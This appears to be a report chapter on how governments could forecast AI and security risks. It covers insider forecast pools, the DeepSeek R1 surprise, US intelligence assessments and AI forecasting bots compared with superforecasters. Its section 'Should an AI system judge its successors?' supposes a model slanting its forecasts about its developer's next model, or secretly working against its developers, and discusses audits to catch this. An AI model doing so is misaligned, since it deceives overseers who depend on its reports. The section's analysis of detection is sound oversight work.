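Governments could ask employees of AI companies for forecasts instead of documents. These employees often know about results long before the public does. One participant in the 2022 tournaments skipped a question about a benchmark because they had known GPT-4's score for months. Their forecasts could give officials some of this knowledge without revealing the details behind it, much as a trader on a classified market can move a price without naming a source.

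Google has tried something similar for its own purposes, opening internal prediction markets in 2005 and 2020. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasts had up to 25 percent less squared error than those of the companies' own experts. But Google's traders were too optimistic about the company. At an AI company, the same bias might lead staff to expect the next model too soon and to underestimate the harm it could do.

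Money could make this worse. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of her company's shares, and the most accurate forecaster wins $10,000. If a high forecast of danger led to new rules that cut the share price by 1 percent, she would lose $20,000, twice the prize. But if 200 colleagues are also answering, her forecast makes up about a two-hundredth of the average. Giving a falsely low number would save her about $100 and hurt her chance of winning. So a large pool of forecasters gives each person little reason to lie, provided managers can't see the individual answers, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief that everyone sincerely shares.

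Staff at the same company read the same internal test results, so adding a second company to a forecasting pool would help more than adding another 200 people from the first. But rivals would be reluctant to join a pool that might reveal their release plans to each other, and competition law could also cause problems.

A government testing institute could get around this by collecting the forecasts. Each company would poll its own staff and send the institute only the median and the number of people who answered. The questions should be ones that insiders can answer better than outsiders, such as whether AI will lead more than half of the company's research by June. The institute would also need the right to check how these questions resolved, because otherwise the company would be scoring its own forecasts. Employees probably have no special insight into how criminals or foreign governments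 will use a model, so other forecasters should answer those questions.

Most employment contracts forbid disclosing confidential information, and a forecast can reveal a lot. If staff gave a 95 percent chance that a model would pass a dangerous threshold by March, an investor could trade on that forecast. The company would therefore have to let staff share their forecasts, and the institute would have to keep them secret. Employees who bet on public prediction markets instead could be subject to the same insider trading rules as soldiers and officials.

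The institute could also ask the public the same questions, as an agency could if it ran both a classified and an open platform. If staff gave a jump in capabilities a much higher chance than outsiders did, they might only be overexcited about their work, but officials could ask the companies to explain the gap within days.

### How DeepSeek surprised Washington

The release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek on 20 January 2025 gives some idea of how governments handle AI surprises. R1 is a reasoning model with downloadable weights, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry.

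In March 1957, seven months before Sputnik's launch, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit that year. The estimate was secret, so the launch still shocked the public.

Anyone who followed DeepSeek's public announcements had two months' notice that a strong Chinese reasoning model, R1, was coming. On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek released a preview of R1, with scores close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview, and promised to publish the weights. In late December it released V3, the model it built R1 on, and put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. A tournament could easily have included a question in November on whether DeepSeek would publish R1's weights by the end of March.

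Whether the warning came early enough depends on what officials would have done with it. Two months would have been enough time to brief the president and prepare a public response, but far too little to redesign export controls on chips, which take years to have their full effect.

The surprise among investors and politicians doesn't prove that the intelligence agencies failed. The agencies may have warned in secret to no effect, or had too little time to persuade anybody. R1 was new in that anyone could download and run it, but it didn't advance the frontier, since OpenAI had previewed comparable abilities four months earlier.

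The government's public response was slow, though. In March 2025 the agencies' yearly threat assessment described China's national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. This was useful background, but it had been Beijing's stated ambition since 2017. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, more than eight months after R1 came out, and found that they trailed the American models it tested.

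### What US intelligence has said in public

The main public statement is the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires and the National Intelligence Council coordinates. The latest edition, from the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), used information available up to 14 March 2026 and focused mainly on threats in the following year. Its AI section described human control of the machines as essential and warned that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy "before they are broadly deployed". The analysts thought AI could help with weapons design and influence cyber operations, and named China as the most capable competitor.

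The 2026 edition gave AI a larger role than earlier editions had, but barely mentioned disinformation. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the 2024 edition discussed the possible use of AI to develop chemical weapons and its use by authoritarian governments for surveillance and fake content, while the 2025 edition dealt more with Russia's use of AI on the battlefield and China's strategy.

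However, the AI section uses none of the probability terms in Directive 203, the intelligence community's rules for analysis, and doesn't estimate when AI might reach any dangerous capability. The only target date it mentions, 2030, is one China set for itself. Elsewhere, the document projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and it judges that hostile hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. Outsiders could later check those judgements for accuracy, which they could never do for the AI section.

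The section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI. But in her statement to the Senate on 18 March, Gabbard (2026), then director of national intelligence, said that AI would "likely" speed up cyber threats, which means a 55 to 80 percent chance on Directive 203's scale. She also spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", without saying how likely this was or when it might happen.

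Her example of a cyber threat was an August 2025 operation in which hackers used an AI tool to extort money from governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. It closely matches a case Anthropic reported publicly that month, in which a criminal used Claude against at least 17 organisations. The agencies may have had other evidence, but their best public example apparently came from a report a company had published seven months earlier.

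Outside reviewers did not treat AI as the document's main weakness. The National Interest (2026) gave the cyber analysis a strong grade but criticized hedging on other subjects, such as the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis.

The House Intelligence Committee was more worried. Its 31 August *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) examined 25 years of reforms and the threats that remained. According to 凤凰网's *911事件25年后，美国又嗅到了新威胁* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying CNBC's coverage, the committee urged the agencies to prepare for rare and extreme AI risks, and warned that frontier models could make it easier for terrorists to plan more destructive attacks. It doubted that companies could fully prevent such uses while the underlying models improved so quickly. It also recommended investing in secure AI tools for collection, analysis and warning.

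IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026) reports that the committee made 20 new recommendations. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said the country could not repeat the "failure of imagination" that investigators found after the 2001 attacks.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Clayton, who had succeeded Gabbard as director, became head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the task force is meant "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest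 groups and religious organisations.

The Super Intelligence Force includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the head of the government's personnel office, Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on whether Clayton leads alone. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names him and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as joint heads, while the Associated Press lists Ferguson as a member. The group reports to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

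The announcement didn't mention forecasting, testing models or warning of dangerous capabilities. Still, Clayton is well placed to warn of them, because few previous warning officials had comparable access. He can read secret reports on foreign laboratories, talk regularly to American companies and take his concerns directly to the president.

Clayton's two roles may also conflict. As director of national intelligence, he might have to tell the president that an American model had become dangerous. That warning could lead to a pause that lets China catch up, and as head of the task force he is responsible for keeping American AI ahead. He would have less reason to hesitate if the rules for raising an alarm were fixed in advance, or if someone outside the task force could raise one.

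### Sober judgement or missed warning?

The agencies' restraint may reflect good judgement. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, calls the agencies the most reasonable guide to the dangers of AI because they treat it as magnifying existing threats. "No human extinction, no superintelligence, no machine uprising," he writes of the 2026 assessment. He also cites RAND research on three possible routes to human extinction (engineered pathogens, nuclear war and geoengineering) and stresses the major physical and practical obstacles to each.

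Intelligence agencies have experience with exaggerated threats, and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs shows how serious the consequences of a mistake can be. AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful. If an agency repeated every prediction of disaster, people would soon stop listening. The assessment's restraint also fits its purpose, since it mainly covers the next year and most catastrophic scenarios are further off.

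But that short horizon also weakens Klippenstein's argument. Leaving extinction out of a one-year list doesn't mean analysts think it unlikely over ten years. He also draws on a Department of Homeland Security assessment from autumn 2024, which was two years old when he wrote and predates R1. The AI section gives no probabilities, so it is compatible with either a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of a dangerous jump.

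Events in 2026 support the more critical reading. Less than six months after the assessment's cut-off date, and well within the year it covered, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. Readers of the assessment's cyber section in March would not have learned that AI might soon find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

It would be unfair to blame the agencies for failing to predict Astra itself, because they could see little of OpenAI's internal work, and forecasters who followed AI closely had also underestimated progress on cybersecurity tests in 2025. But their analysts could have published a probability that some model would reach such a level within a year, without naming a company or a month. Readers could then have judged whether to prepare.

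A classified assessment may have included this. The House committee's members can read much more than the public, and they still urged the agencies to prepare better, which suggests that any secret work hadn't reassured them. Even good secret work couldn't have helped most of the people who would have to respond. Hospitals, power companies and software firms run many of the systems an AI-assisted attacker would target, and few of their managers have security clearances.

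## Can AI forecasters do the work of the crowd?

Before language models could forecast, IARPA tested whether simpler software could improve a human crowd's forecasts in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ran from 2017 to May 2020. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) explains that statistical models do well when there is plenty of past data and badly on rare events. People can use knowledge that isn't in any database, so a system that combined the two might beat either alone.

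### What statistical models added

The main trial ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions, such as what petrol would cost in Nairobi that November. The organisers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, and paid them $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts. Benjamin's team randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of its website. One showed charts of past data where these existed, another added a model's forecast, and the third also let users adjust the model. A control group of 538 people used a separate site with neither charts nor models.

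Most of the useful models simply extrapolated from a series of past figures. The team's best formula gave a forecast from one of these models as much weight as the forecasts of eight people of average skill.

IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports that the best hybrid forecast improved on the best control-group forecast by 10 percent, with a Brier score of 0.307 against 0.340 on the 0-to-2 scale. Benjamin and colleagues later recalculated the forecasts one change at a time and found that very little of this gain came from the models. A better formula for pooling the control group's forecasts accounted for 31 percent of it. Adding the forecasts of the hybrid team's own participants brought the total to 97 percent, and the models supplied the last 3 percent. The winning system drew on both groups, so it used forecasts from about twice as many people as the forecast it beat.

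The models helped more on questions where the team's strongest model could make a forecast. People who saw a model's forecast produced a pooled forecast about 6 percent more accurate than that of people who didn't, and adding the model's forecast to the pool improved accuracy by another 2 to 3 percent. None of these effects was statistically significant by itself.

Models helped more when a few people had to cover many questions. When the team deleted some of the human forecasts, accuracy fell less if the pool included models. The accuracy of people and models also correlated at only 0.3 across questions, so one often did well where the other did badly.

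### How a language model makes a forecast

The competition's best models could project a trend from past data but couldn't use the news. Language models can use both, and companies now sell forecasting systems that run on them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system split the research among several AI agents, cited 212 sources and gave a 7 percent chance. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8 percent and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The three forecasts are close, but nobody can score them until 2040.

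Cassi AI's system, one of the strongest, works similarly. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant documents. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Metaculus uses a simpler method for the bots it runs as a baseline. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one story that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The model then gives a probability. The bot repeats this five times and combines the answers.

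Many developers also correct the result with a formula fitted to past questions:

new log-odds = c + a × old log-odds.

When c is zero, this is the extremizing step the Good Judgment Project used. A negative c corrects a system whose probabilities are too high on average. If c is −0.3 and a is 1, a forecast of 60 percent becomes 53 percent. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, reports that this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

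Some of these habits are bad for warning. Metaculus reminds the model in its instructions that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a tournament in which two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolve as "no", but it will make a system slow to forecast a jump. In autumn 2025, 38 percent of the prize-winning bot makers also set upper or lower limits on their forecasts, to protect against one disastrous mistake. If an agency's system had a lower limit of 5 percent, it would report a 5 percent risk of attack both before and after the risk rose from 1 to 4 percent.

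### Have they caught up with the best people?

The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions are drawn from databases, such as what a share price will be on a future date, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least the observed margin 41 percent of the time by chance. The figure was about 15 percent for the other two companies' systems, so the case for a tie is weaker. The economist Tim Harford gives later scores in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Superforecasters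 scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

The institute had predicted this fairly well by extending a straight line through its scores. In October 2025 that method gave a date of November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the answer, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

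A more serious objection for warning is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters scored by 11 August 2026 had reliably beaten the price it was shown. Those forecasters include the superforecasters, so the finding doesn't show that people are better than AI systems. But it does mean these questions reveal little about how well an AI system would forecast a new danger that no market covers.

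Metaculus's contests are better evidence on this point, because the site hides the human forecasts from the bots. Ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. To score a question, it divides the probability the bots gave the true outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. The last column of the table shows the probability the bots would have to give the true outcome of a yes-or-no question to get their average score, if the Pros gave it 50 percent.

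| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Bots' equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The Pros' lead in the two 2026 seasons was too small to distinguish from luck. Still, four of the ten Pros individually finished the summer ahead of every bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

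Bots also entered the Metaculus Cup, the site's open tournament. A system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer contest still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports these results in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He compares them to exhibition matches because entrants didn't compete under strict head-to-head conditions.

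Together, the contests show that the best AI systems are about as good as a strong human panel on public questions that resolve within a few months. Most questions in ACE and the ICPM were of this kind.

### What an agency would gain

AI forecasters largely solve the crowd's old problem of low participation. The better bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey cost about $1.40 per question. At that price, an agency could update forecasts on 1,000 questions every day for about $510,000 a year. Even at Alexander's $8, it would pay about $2.9 million. ACE reportedly cost $5 million a year for 100 to 150 questions.

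An AI system can also work on a classified network without needing a phone or breaks, and it has no career that a manager could harm. If it can read every relevant report and trace where each one came from, it can count an intercept once, whereas a crowd of analysts might count it many times. But it would need approval to access several compartments, and a spy who gained access to the system could then learn a great deal from one place.

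It would also need fresh public news. One system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without its search tool. An agency could copy news onto the classified network, but it couldn't let the system search the open internet freely, because a query about a particular general could reveal as much as a tournament question about him.

AI systems also provide what readers of the ICPM's prices lacked, which was the reasoning behind the numbers. They explain every forecast and list their sources. Harford warns that language models are as good as experts at justifying themselves plausibly, so a good explanation doesn't prove that the number is right. But it can still expose a weak forecast. The Financial Times tested an AI system on American interest rate decisions and found that it did no worse than the market. In one case the system explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers",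 so a reader could see that the forecast added little to the market price.

However cheap the forecasts are, a forecasting programme still needs an owner and a minister who is interested in the results. Someone also has to choose the questions, settle the outcomes and keep the scores for years. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from human platforms, and one of its four sources was the RAND site that had closed by August.

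De Neufville thinks AI could overcome some of the indifference. An official could ask how likely a war is and what would make it more or less likely, and get answers in minutes. This is a good reply to the complaint that a bare probability is useless. But the follow-up questions are mostly conditional, and AI systems have been worse at conditional questions.

### Conditions, long horizons and rare events

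The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measurement.

Even a good conditional forecast may not tell a government what its policy would do. Suppose a government would restrict the publication of model weights only after a frightening cyberattack. A forecaster could then correctly give further attacks a higher chance if the government restricts weights than if it doesn't, even though the restriction reduces the danger. To isolate the policy's effect, the forecaster would have to compare restricting with not restricting in cases that are otherwise alike, for example first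 where an attack has already happened, then where none has. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, more than any human panel would answer, but an AI system could answer them all for about $1,400 at the price above. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

There is even less evidence on long-range forecasts. Metaculus's spring tournament ran from January to mid-April, and its questions resolved by the end of May. Hospitals that need nine months to replace vulnerable software would be relying on longer-range forecasts than these contests have tested.

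Rare events are hard for statistical models to forecast because there are few cases to learn from. Language models can reason about an unprecedented event by analogy, as people do, but developers can't use past outcomes to check or correct the resulting forecast. The correction that lowers a 60 percent forecast to 53 would also lower a 4 percent forecast to 3, even though it would have been validated only on ordinary questions.

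AI progress has been a particular weakness. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but AI solved one. One likely cause is that a model's training data end months before anyone uses it. Searching the news helps, but the Metaculus review cites research in which models' forecasts got worse as their training data aged, even when they could look up recent articles. Outdated knowledge probably hurts forecasts most in fields that change as quickly as AI.

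### Many copies, one mistake

A thousand copies of one model wouldn't give an agency a thousand independent forecasters. Human analysts who read the same reports share errors, and copies of a model share their training as well as the reports. Nobody seems to have measured how correlated the copies' errors are on warning questions. If the correlation between any two copies' errors were 0.8, for example, the average of five copies would be as reliable as 1.19 independent forecasts, and the average of a thousand would be as reliable as 1.25.

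Adding weak forecasters to a team can make its forecasts worse. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the spring contest, a team of two bots beat the best single bot, teams of up to ten did about as well as the team of two, and larger teams did worse.

The usual remedy is to combine models from several developers. Some bot makers include xAI's Grok because its errors tend to differ from those of other models, even if it isn't the most accurate. The Metaculus review recommends combining three to seven runs across different model families.

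Bots from different makers can be less varied than they seem. When Metaculus surveyed its spring contestants, the ten best-placed outside respondents all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine used the same version, GPT-5.4. An agency that bought forecasts from three of these bot makers might think it had three independent opinions, even though a weakness in one model could affect them all. It should ask suppliers which models they use and measure how often different suppliers make large errors on the same questions.

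### Should an AI system judge its successors?

An AI model used to forecast dangerous AI capabilities may come from the company whose next model it is assessing. Harford finds it "not wholly reassuring" that the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make such forecasts. A developer could train a model to give reassuring forecasts about its products, or the model could have an unintended bias. In the worst case, the model would already be working against its developers' wishes, and its forecasts of whether the next model is dangerous would be unreliable.

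Scoring forecasts on resolved questions is a safeguard against bias, but detecting a modest bias takes many questions. Suppose an AI system assigns a 5 percent chance to dangers whose true chance is 10 percent. An auditor with 100 separate questions might raise the alarm if ten or more of the events happened, since that would occur less than 3 percent of the time if the forecasts were right. She would catch the bias only about 55 percent of the time, and there won't be 100 resolved questions about dangerous successor models. A good record on elections and oil prices wouldn't rule out the bias, because it might affect only questions about the developer's own models.

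An agency can check for bias more quickly by putting the same question to models from rival developers, or by removing the company's name from the evidence and seeing whether the forecast changes. Neither check would reveal a bias that all the models share, which is a reason to keep a human panel as well.

Some of the panel would have to forecast without AI. Top forecasters already use it for research, and in an experiment with 991 people, an assistant running on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, improved people's forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. An agency could let half its panel use AI and ask the other half to work without it. The second group would probably be less accurate, but if it disagreed sharply with the AI forecasters, analysts would have a reason to look more closely.

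Agreement between human and AI forecasters would be less informative, because both groups can make the same mistake, as they did when they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. A human panel can therefore help detect a bias specific to AI systems, but not a mistake that both groups make.

### Plans for machines in strategic warning

The most detailed proposal for intelligence agencies predates these results. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. They blamed scarce and inconsistent data on rare events, and the difficulty of predicting what individual leaders will do. Writing for an American think tank and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, they proposed a joint project in three phases:

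1. The two countries would build shared datasets on past crises, with common standards for recording events and leaders' intentions.
2. Agencies would give analysts a set of different models, compare the results and treat them as evidence to weigh, not as finished intelligence.
3. They would build a simulation of world politics and run it thousands of times to see how conflicts might start.

The second phase looks the most practical now. Bots have matched the Pros mainly by reading ordinary news, so an agency can test them before it has a perfect database. The simulation is a riskier investment because it can produce only the kinds of crisis its designers included.

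AI has been used for warning in a few cases. The American military's Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and a system from the company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Both dealt with military action, which leaves traces such as troop movements and has many precedents. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that, as of April 2025, American and British agencies used some AI tools for particular purposes but hadn't adopted them on a large scale. In August 2026, the House Intelligence Committee recommended investing in secure AI tools for warning.

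Balakrishnan and colleagues also argue that agencies need to use AI themselves to be able to warn about it. Analysts who check a system's forecasts every week would notice when a new version became much better at research, perhaps before a benchmark confirmed it. But they would be using models that companies had already released or supplied to the government, so they could still miss a jump in capability inside a laboratory.
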